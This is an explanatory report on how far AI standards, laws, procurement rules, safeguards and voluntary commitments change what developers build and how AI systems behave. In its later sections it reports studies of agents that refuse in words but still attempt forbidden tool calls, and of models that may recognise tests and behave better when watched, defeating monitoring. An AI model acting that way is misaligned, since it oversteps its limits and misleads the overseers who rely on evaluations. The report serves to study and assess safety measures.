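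Late standards helped delay the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, these rules were due to apply after two or three years, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. In July 2026 legislators amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, explaining that the late standards, and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures, had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

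It is reasonable to give companies the technical details before enforcing the rules, especially small companies that can't afford to work out their own interpretation. But people affected by standalone systems, such as job applicants, must wait 16 more months for the protections. Waiting for the standards also lets a slow standards committee, in effect, delay the law, even though following the standards was never compulsory.

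Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider will have to prepare technical documentation and assess whether its system conforms. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider can do the assessment itself. Regulators can still investigate a provider that followed every standard and order it to correct or withdraw a dangerous system. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

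Whether the presumption of conformity rewards safer systems depends on each standard's requirements. Under EN 18286, a provider earns the presumption through sound management. A standard that set a system test and a pass mark would tie the same legal benefit to how the system performs.

### Federal procurement

A government can bind its suppliers through contracts, even where no law regulates their products. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 lists minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, roughly, systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. OMB told agencies in M-25-22 to buy AI on terms that let them carry out those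 practices.

The duty to test a system and assess its impact falls on the agency, and a vendor takes on only the obligations in its contract. An agency that buys a system to flag benefit claims for possible fraud, for example, needs a contract that gives it enough access and information to do this work. If a high-impact system doesn't meet the minimum practices, the agency has to stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. If the agency stops using the system, the vendor could lose the work.

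In December 2025 OMB added conditions for large language models in M-26-04, which carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, guidance for users and a way to report bad output. A vendor can supply most of this without changing its model. The testing in M-25-21 is more likely to show whether a system works, but each agency decides what result is good enough.

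At the end of 2025, OMB did not generally require vendors to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to sell to federal agencies, though an agency could ask for one in a particular contract. Agencies also add their own clauses, so a vendor has to work from the actual solicitation.

### What bank supervisors expect

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and estimate their own losses. The Federal Reserve's first general guidance on managing the risks of such models was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 it replaced that letter with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

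The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. It covers traditional statistical models and AI models, except generative and agentic AI, which the regulators left out because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore covers a machine learning model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, but not an AI agent that negotiates repayment plans with them, for which the bank has to work out suitable controls under its general risk management. In July the consultancy CRA reported in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information on generative and agentic AI.

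For the models its guidance covers, the Federal Reserve wants banks to match their effort to each model's purpose and how much depends on it. A bank would normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes this impossible, the bank should consider temporary controls, such as limits on the model's use. People with relevant expertise, enough independence and enough influence to force changes should challenge the model throughout its life. The bank should also look at risks across models, since several can fail at once if they share data or assumptions.

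After release, "outcomes analysis" compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank would investigate and might adjust or rebuild the model. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the vendor won't reveal its code or data.

The regulators state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". But they can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound banking practices. A bank would not be criticized just for skipping validation, but it might be if it then used a badly flawed model to make large loans. The regulators prescribe no certificate or other form of proof, and they mention neither the AI RMF nor ISO/IEC 42001.

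Outcomes analysis ties the guidance more closely to real performance than a list of required documents would. But the regulators define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a model wrongly turns down 500 creditworthy people, the bank loses the profit on 500 loans, which may be trivial for a bank with $30 billion in assets. The bank also doesn't see whether those people would have repaid, so comparing predictions with actual defaults won't reveal the mistake.

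## Controlled experiments on developers and on safeguards

Even when a law or contract makes a company follow a guidance document, people are safer only if the company's engineers build something different as a result and the difference improves how the system behaves. Researchers can test the first step by giving guidance to some developers and not to others, then comparing what they build. Assigning developers to the groups at random prevents careful people from ending up mostly in the group that follows the guidance. Researchers can test the second step by running a system with and without a safeguard and counting the harmful actions.

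The developer experiments described here tested a code of ethics and instructions about password security. None tested the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or a cloud provider's framework, so they are only indirect evidence about those documents.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes a code of ethics to guide computing professionals' decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then considered 11 decisions, such as whether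 to take company data home on a personal drive, and chose one of two actions or "unsure".

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software kept a car's emissions within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who saw the code, 21 (43%) said they would build such software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who did not see it.

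The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. For the emissions question, a rough 95% interval runs from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24, so the code might have changed the minds of one professional in eight without the experiment detecting it. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a written code with a vague appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. Participants only said what they would do, without pressure from a manager or deadline to do otherwise. In other fields, several earlier experiments found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect.

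Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the study did not randomly assign who knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. A better test would tell the story to a random half of the participants.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, reviewed 21 AI guidelines and was similarly pessimistic. He argued that they mostly do not affect decisions because the penalties for ignoring them are weak. Only two contained any real technical explanation, so a willing engineer would not have learned much from the others about what to build. His argument is theoretical, and he did not measure what developers did.

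### Telling developers to store passwords securely

Password storage suits an experiment because researchers can score the result. If a website stores passwords as plain text, anyone who steals its database can read them. A secure site stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that is very hard to reverse. It adds random data, called a salt, to each password before scrambling it, so two people with the same password get different hashes.

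For *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) began with 20 computer science students, and a follow-up brought the total to 40. The students built the registration page of a university social network. The researchers told half of them to store passwords securely and gave the other half no such instruction.

Many of the students who failed said afterwards that they would have protected the passwords if they had been working for a real company. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish a photo-sharing site (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). One freelancer suspected that the job was a study, which left 42 for the main comparison.

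| | Told to store passwords securely | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used some security | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers who used some security in their first submission | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers whose first submission scored 6 out of 7 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

The instruction had a large effect on whether developers did anything about security, but much less on whether they did it well. "Some security" includes old hashing methods that experts no longer consider safe, and 5 of the 13 freelancers in the second row scored only 1 point out of 7. A score of 6 roughly corresponds to industry practice. By that standard, the difference is 5 freelancers against 2, which could easily be chance.

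Among the freelancers, 25 of 51 accepted the job when the offer mentioned security, compared with 23 of 32 when it did not. Developers who knew little about security may have been more likely to decline offers that mentioned it, which would make the instruction look more effective than it was. This can't explain the students' results, because they had already joined the study.

When freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, researchers posing as the client asked for secure storage. Of the 18 freelancers who got this request, 12 then used a hash, and the extra work typically took about three hours. But the researchers deliberately played a client who knew little about security and accepted anything that looked scrambled, and 14 of the 43 accepted submissions were still insecure. An organisation that requires a safety test but can't judge the results may similarly approve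 a bad system.

The tools also affected the scores. Half of the students used a software framework with a secure storage library. Almost all of those who used some security with this framework scored 6, while students who had to assemble the protection themselves scored between 2 and 6. A safe default therefore seems to make up for some of the knowledge that developers need to follow an instruction.

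### When developers use AI assistants

In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the password task with 21 students in 2023 and 80 freelancers in 2024. They randomly assigned participants to receive an instruction to store passwords securely, an instruction to use an AI assistant, both or neither.

The security instruction still significantly raised the freelancers' scores, and telling them to use AI as well did not weaken the effect. Freelancers who used AI while concentrating on security scored higher than those who did not use it. However, some of them chose whether to use AI, so this comparison is weaker than one between randomly assigned groups.

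The student recordings show why access to good advice may not be enough. One student, who had no security instruction, asked ChatGPT about checking passwords and got an answer that included a recommended hashing method. The student copied the other suggestions but left out the hashing. Two students who had the instruction got a good recommendation but struggled to install the library it needed. They asked for something simpler and ended up with weaker protection.

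Participants in 2023 and 2024 mostly copied pieces of code from a chat window, but coding agents can now write and test whole programs. Security instructions may now have to reach the agent as well as the developer. The experiment doesn't show whether agents respond to such instructions as people do.

### General principles and specific instructions

The specific password instruction did much better than the general principles in the ACM code, but its specificity may not be the reason, because the experiments differed in other ways. McNamara and colleagues asked about intentions, while Naiakshina and colleagues examined code. The password instruction also came from the client, who could refuse to accept the work, so it was closer to a product requirement than to guidance. A similar request in a voluntary framework might have less effect.

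The instruction to "store passwords securely" also gave developers a goal but no method, and many chose a bad method. Specifying the method and the minimum settings might have raised the scores, but none of these experiments tested that.

The timing of guidance may also matter. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an online experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 software developers. Some received a security warning and advice from the programming library while they worked, and 73% of those developers improved their insecure code. An engineer who read a framework six months earlier gets no such warning while working, but a company could put some of its guidance into the tools its engineers use.

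Many AI standards include requests that organisations think and document, which probably have smaller effects than direct instructions. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) tested such a request by prompting some developers to write a specification before they stored passwords. They did slightly better than the others ($p = 0.027$), with an effect size of 0.209. This means that in a random pair of developers, one from each group, the prompted developer would score higher about 21 percentage points more often than they would score lower. But across the study, only 38% of developers hashed the passwords and only 14% salted them, though both are basic protections.

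Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, came closer to AI development. They required five student teams to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics, while designing futuristic prototypes. In interviews afterwards, the students showed more sense of responsibility for their designs, even though the method was compulsory. But there was no comparison group, and the students had taken a ten-week course that included lectures on the method, so they knew what their teachers hoped to hear. The interviews also can't show whether the prototypes were safer.

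### Students, freelancers and working teams

Researchers often use students because professionals are expensive and busy. For password storage, students seem to be a reasonable substitute. Without an instruction to do so, 4 of 22 freelancers protected the passwords, compared with none of 20 students, a difference that could be due to chance. Yardim and colleagues cite a later study in which the instruction and the choice of framework also had significant effects among developers, and another in which developers behaved much the same whether they thought the work was for a company or for research.

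The results of these tasks are harder to generalise to a company. The freelancers worked alone for a few days on one feature, with at most one sentence about security. In a company, a reviewer or security team might catch plain-text passwords even if nobody had mentioned them, so the instruction could add less than it did in the experiments. But a single sentence is easy to remember, while the Australian technical standard has 148 criteria, and a team under deadline pressure may treat most of them as paperwork.

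Password storage also has a known solution that a competent developer can copy in an afternoon. There is no equivalent for making a language model truthful or an agent reliable. Telling a team to "make the agent safe" may prompt them to act, as the password instruction did, but they are less likely to find a method that works.

### Whether users notice a guideline

Microsoft has 18 guidelines for how AI products should interact with people, for example by explaining what they can do and making their mistakes easy to correct. *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys* (Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate experiment on each guideline. Participants read descriptions of two invented office products, one that followed the guideline and one that violated it, and said which they would prefer. The researchers also varied whether the product worked well "most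 of the time" or only "sometimes".

Two of the 18 experiments failed because participants didn't notice the intended difference. In the other 16, which had 1,043 usable responses, 87% preferred the product that followed the guideline. That share ranged from 61% for showing information relevant to the user's work to 98% for explaining why the system did something. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, and one of them, Saleema Amershi, had led the work on the guidelines.

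One of the failures, on the guideline to make clear how well a system works, is particularly relevant to safety. In that test, one product offered "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like". Of the 60 participants who had read carefully, 22 could not tell the products apart, and another 20 noticed the different word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. A company could mark this guideline as met after a similar change of wording and leave its users as overconfident as before.

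People can also prefer a product for reasons that have little to do with safety. In the experiment on explanations, reading that an explanation was available increased participants' trust, even though they never saw one. If the system is often wrong, more trust could do harm. The surveys are therefore good evidence about first impressions, but they don't show whether developers follow the guidelines or whether users of real products make fewer mistakes.

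### Safeguards on AI agents

Even if many more developers add a safeguard, the reduction in harm depends on how well the safeguard works. Suppose an instruction raised the share of teams that add a safeguard from 19% to 62%, as it did in the freelancer password experiment, and the safeguard prevented 65% of harmful actions. Harmful actions across all teams would fall by about a third, because some teams would have added the safeguard anyway and others still would not.

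Safeguards also have to cover an AI agent's actions. An agent acts through tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a database or sending a message. *Mind the GAP* (2026) tested six leading models in six regulated fields and found that models sometimes refused a harmful request in their written answer but attempted the forbidden tool call anyway. The experiments varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Even when the prompt stressed safety, there were 219 such cases across the six models.

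Changing the wording of the prompt changed the rate of safe tool use by 21 percentage points for the least sensitive model and 57 for the most sensitive. Of 18 comparisons between prompts, 16 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. So instructions can change the behavior of models as well as developers, though not reliably enough to be the only safeguard.

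The researchers also tested runtime governance, in which software outside the model applies rules to its tool calls. This reduced information leaks for all six models but had no detectable effect on how often they attempted forbidden calls. Any forbidden call that the rules missed could still go ahead.

These results count against relying mainly on text filters, the main focus of Microsoft's safety advice for Azure. They support the Australian requirement to test how agents use their tools.

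Koch summarises several other evaluations of agents. In one, ToolSafe, a safeguard that checks an agent's individual steps, reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average. The agents also completed about 10% more of their legitimate tasks, perhaps because they spent less effort on the attacker's instructions. This is encouraging because people usually expect safeguards to make a system less useful.

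A 65% reduction can still leave many harmful calls if the starting rate is high. An agent that made 40 harmful calls per 100 attacks would still make 14, while one that made 1 would average 0.35. In another evaluation that Koch cites, no agent scored above 60% for safety. In a third, leading models without specialised safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites. Newer models may do better, but an agent with scores like these would need a person to approve its serious actions.

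### Passing information between safeguards

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) tested whether safeguards work better when they share information. The system makes four decisions around a small language model: whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to answer, and whether to release the answer. When the researchers kept every safeguard but stopped the final check from seeing the evidence collected earlier, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

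An auditor using a checklist would not find this problem, because both versions had the same safeguards, including an output check.

The result also complicates the case for independent layers. A final check with access to the earlier evidence can detect an answer that contradicts it, but if the evidence is wrong, the model and the check may make the same mistake. A designer could share the evidence with one check and have another verify important facts against a separate source. Zhou and colleagues studied single requests with no memory of earlier ones, so their figures may not apply to long conversations or to agents that work for hours.

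### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also try to limit what a model learns, for example by removing cyberattack material from its training data. Suppose a developer's previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and its new model, trained without this material, scores 80% but would have scored 90% with it.

The change reduces successes by only about a ninth, but it doubles failures, from 10% of tasks to 20%. Even so, the new model keeps five-sixths of its gain over the old one. A model may be able to work out a lot about hacking from general knowledge of programming and computer networks, which a developer could not remove without making the model far less useful. The test score also doesn't show whether the tasks the model can no longer do were the most dangerous ones.

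Unlike a filter, this kind of safeguard doesn't depend on recognising bad requests, so it has no wrongly blocked requests to count. It would give less help to criminals, but also to people with legitimate reasons to use the missing knowledge, such as a security engineer testing her own company's network.

### What wrongly blocked requests cost

A reduction in harm from a filter or other check is hard to interpret without knowing the share of ordinary requests it wrongly blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack. Accuracy figures such as those for SafeShield combine wrongly blocked answers with wrongly released ones, so two systems could both be 96% accurate while one wrongly blocks far more answers than the other.

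Tests can also make wrongful blocking look like a smaller problem than it is, because they usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful requests than a real service receives. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. If only 1% of a service's requests were harmful, the filter would block more than two harmless requests for every harmful one.

| | Test with equal numbers | Service where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful |
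|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 20 | 19,980 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 98% | 4% |

The filter performs equally well in both columns of this invented example, but in the service it blocks 22 harmless requests for every harmful one. That may be acceptable if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but not if they are mild insults. Developers should therefore test filters on a sample of ordinary traffic as well as on attacks, and decide beforehand how many wrongly blocked requests they will accept.

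### Why test results may not predict use

The results above may not hold if conditions change even slightly. In *Mind the GAP*, changing only the wording of the system prompt shifted the rate of safe tool use by up to 57 percentage points. A company that rewrites an agent's prompt after testing may therefore no longer know how safe the agent is. The same is true if the company adds a tool or the supplier updates the model. This is a good reason to repeat the tests after each such change, which the Australian standard recommends but does not require. Benchmarks also use a fixed set of attacks, so they may miss the new methods attackers adopt once a safeguard is in use.

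Some leading models have also shown signs of detecting when they are being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will make it look safer than it is. Engineers wrote the Volkswagen software to behave this way, but a model could learn to do so in training without anyone intending it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it doesn't recognise a situation as a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 80% of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate will be 0.4%. If a later version recognises 95%, the measured rate will fall to 0.1%, and the developer may report a fourfold improvement even though the model is just as dangerous in use.

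A model may show signs of recognising a test without changing its behaviour. A developer can look for a difference by comparing the tests in which the model showed these signs with those in which it did not, though a model may recognise a test without showing any sign of it. Checking a random sample of real use avoids much of this problem, but serious failures may be too rare to appear in the sample, and any that do appear have already affected someone. A developer can also have a monitor read the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may leave out things that influenced the model's behaviour. Even if the monitor finds nothing wrong, the model may act differently in real use.

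## What organisations report and what outside checks find

The experiments don't show how many real organisations follow the guidance. To find out, researchers can ask the organisations or look for public evidence such as policies and audit reports. Staff may want to make their employer look good. Outsiders are more independent, but they miss things that staff know because they usually see only what the organisation publishes.

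### Surveys of business leaders

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has the best recent adoption figures. In a 2025 survey that the AI Index team ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 36% of organisations said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 33% said the AI RMF did. More cited the EU's data protection law (60%) and the EU AI Act (43%), and 12% cited no influence.

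The survey covered several regions and industries but not China. An earlier edition had more than 750 respondents in 38 countries, according to McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*. The 2025 questionnaire was the first to list the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as options, so the survey cannot yet show a trend for either.

A company can be influenced by a standard without following it. One that borrowed two paragraphs of the AI RMF for its AI policy could truthfully tick the same box as one that had worked through all 72 subcategories. Companies that follow the framework have presumably also been influenced by it, so 33% is probably closer to an upper limit on use among the respondents than to an estimate of it. For the same reason, the 36% for ISO/IEC 42001 is not the share of companies certified to it.

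A common claim is that 40–60% of Fortune 500 companies use the AI RMF. The AI Index survey can't confirm or refute this, because it included much smaller companies and asked about the framework's influence rather than its use. The claim means little unless the people making it can say who counted the companies, when, and what they counted as use.

In the same survey, the share of organisations that reported having no responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. Average maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale, where 2 means that an organisation is still integrating its practices and 3 means that all the necessary ones are in place. Organisations did not always act on the risks they recognised. For example, 44% considered unintended actions by AI systems a relevant risk, but only 29% said they were actively reducing it.

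The answers about results are harder to believe. A quarter of respondents said their policies had reduced the number of AI incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. But only 8% of organisations reported any incidents, the same share as in 2024. Some respondents may have been thinking of incidents in earlier years, or ones they believed they had prevented. Either way, they were giving an impression of what would have happened without the policies, which they could not observe.

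### Why product teams find principles hard to apply

Surveys of leaders reveal little about what happens when a team has a product to release. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) went to people closer to release decisions. They interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs in several countries. All of them used generative AI at work or were building it into products.

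About 77% of the survey respondents said they or their team lacked clarity about what "responsibility" looks like. Another 46% lacked resources or tools, and 37% lacked incentives. (The figures don't quite fit together. Since 27% ticked "none" when asked about challenges, at least 4% must have ticked both "none" and a lack of clarity, unless one of the figures is wrong.)

Respondents were more likely to have taken steps that one person can take cheaply than steps that need a team and a budget.

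| What respondents said they had done | Share |
|---|---|
| Considered and protected data privacy | 47% |
| Taken training in responsible AI | 43% |
| Asked about a model or its data to learn its limitations | 38% |
| Tested for fairness or bias | 30% |
| Audited generative AI tools | 25% |
| Carried out red teaming | 14% |
| None of the listed practices | 20% |

The interviews help explain this pattern. One manager said that promotions depended on releasing products, so a colleague who blocked a release without offering a way forward threatened the manager's career. Another, at a company with many layers of approval, assumed that somebody else had already checked that the AI tool was responsible to use. Several said they couldn't judge the risks of another company's model because the company disclosed so little about it.

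Earlier interview studies found a similar problem from the point of view of ethics specialists and software engineers. According to Smith and colleagues, Ali and colleagues found in 2023 that ethics specialists at technology companies spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources, and presented their proposals as ways to improve product quality. Widder and colleagues found that software engineers also thought they had to convince product managers. But the product managers in the newer study mostly thought that ethical decisions belonged to senior management or specialist teams. If everyone thinks the decision is someone else's, a team can release a risky product without anyone having decided that the risk was acceptable.

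Interviews are useful for finding mechanisms like this, which suggest where a standard might help. Under GOVERN 2.1 of the AI RMF, an organisation documents who is responsible for what, which could stop people from assuming that a colleague has done the checking. But following a standard could also backfire if a new approval committee gives a busy manager one more reason to believe that the product is fine by the time it reaches her.

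Interviews can't measure how often these things happen. They also can't measure how much difference a standard makes, because nobody can observe how the same team would have worked if its company had never adopted any principles. The interviewees came partly through a large technology company and one another's recommendations, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

Smith and colleagues found in the larger survey that respondents whose organisations had a policy on generative AI had 14.4 times the odds of reporting red teaming, controlling for company size and industry. The difference in likelihood is smaller than the difference in odds. For example, if 5% of respondents without a policy reported red teaming, 14.4 times the odds would mean about 43% of those with a policy did, which is less than nine times the share. Only about 43 of the 303 respondents had done any red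 teaming, so the estimate is probably imprecise.

The association may not be causal either. A company whose leaders care about safety may write a policy and pay for red teaming, but it might have paid for the red teaming without the policy. In the experiment with the ACM code of ethics, researchers randomly chose who saw the code and detected no effect. Smith and colleagues, whose work Google funded, also relied on self-reports rather than observing respondents at work.

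### Looking for bias audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 let researchers check documents themselves. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote have had to commission an independent bias audit every year and post the results. They must also tell applicants about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents in October and November 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and asked employers to correct any mistakes in them.

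| | Employers examined | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students couldn't have found notices that employers sent only after someone applied. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell University graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

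Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's result alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only the one that gives the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

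In the audits that employers did post, only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level below which American discrimination investigators often see a warning sign. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7.

That may reflect which audits employers choose to post more than how the tools perform. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that posts a low one gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though they couldn't establish why.

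This effect could be strong. In a hypothetical example, if 40 of 100 audits contained a bad ratio, and employers posted half of the good audits but only a tenth of the bad ones, the public would see 30 good audits and 4 bad ones. About 12% of the posted audits would contain a bad ratio, compared with 40% of all audits.

Wright and colleagues found 19 public audit reports a month after the law took effect, and Gerchick et al. (2025) found 44 by early November 2024. The totals come from different searches, and neither shows how many employers should have posted a report.

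### The state's audit of enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency responsible for the law, could in principle find out which employers were breaking it. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency.

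The agency had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these involved matters such as the independence of a company's auditor, the data and methods, and how the company had posted the results. The apparent compliance rate depended heavily on who was checking, though one company can have several violations, so the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law.

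The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits. These lists would have excluded any employer that used a covered tool and published nothing, which would have been the more serious case.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It has promised to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools, which would give an outsider some of the information that only staff have now. But it declined to investigate why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. Because most complaints were misdirected and the agency did not routinely look for violators, it would be expected to see little evidence of non-compliance even if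 violations were common.

### Scoring AI companies on their commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including red teaming their models, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.) In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company 1 for an indicator if they found enough evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and 0 otherwise.

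The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024 and had less than six months to produce anything. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models' capabilities and safety, but most of their other commitments did not include publishing anything. A company with excellent security might not describe it publicly, to avoid helping thieves. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so the commitment on model weights hardly applied to them.

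A zero is stronger evidence that a company hasn't done the work when companies that do it usually publish it. If half of all companies protected their weights well, and one in five of those published convincing evidence, 44% of the companies that published nothing would still have good protection. An outsider would therefore learn little from a zero. If nine in ten published, only about 9% of the silent companies would have good protection, and a zero would be fairly strong evidence of poor protection. Public reporting on model capabilities is probably closer to the second case, because the companies promised to publish it.

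A high score does not show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, because Wang and colleagues could not tell what companies would have done without them. OpenAI, for example, was already red teaming its models before it signed.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored what 12 companies promise in their frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so AI companies could come much closer to the other industries' standards by matching what their peers already promise.

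The frameworks were especially weak on defining how much risk is acceptable, where every company scored below 25%. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to show that they broke a promise. They may have a legal reason to keep using such vague language. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and a company can avoid violations by promising very little.

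The newest similar assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its panel of experts graded nine companies, and the grades for safety frameworks ranged from B− to F. Overall, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The B− can't be compared with the 34% from December 2025, because different people applied different criteria.

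The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems reached specified levels of danger. This is a problem for scores based on whether companies keep their promises, because a company that deletes its most demanding promise can no longer break it. Scores based on how strong the promises are, like those of Stelling and colleagues, would fall. Neither kind of score measures how a model behaves in use, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers not to treat the index as certifying a model's behaviour.

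### Australian agencies' transparency statements

Governments also publish promises about AI. Australia's policy on government use of AI requires agencies to name accountable officials and publish a statement about how they use AI. A tracker at the Australian National University saves these statements, records each change, and marks wording that comes from a template or also appears in other agencies' statements.

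The Digital Transformation Agency is an interesting test because it has its own AI policy team and wrote the government's technical standard for AI. The tracker has followed the agency's statement since November 2025 and recorded three changes, the latest on 1 May 2026. The agency names its officials, lists its uses of AI and describes who must monitor each system, so it appears to do what the policy requires.

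Parts of the statement are out of date, however. One of the changes replaced the chief technology officer with the head of the AI branch as an accountable official, but the next paragraph still assigns a list of responsibilities to the chief technology officer. The May version also says the agency "will be introducing" an AI tool for assessing applications to a supplier panel in February 2026. These are small mistakes, and they don't show that anyone neglected the systems. But the first makes it unclear who is responsible for carrying out the policy, which is the main thing the statement is meant to explain.

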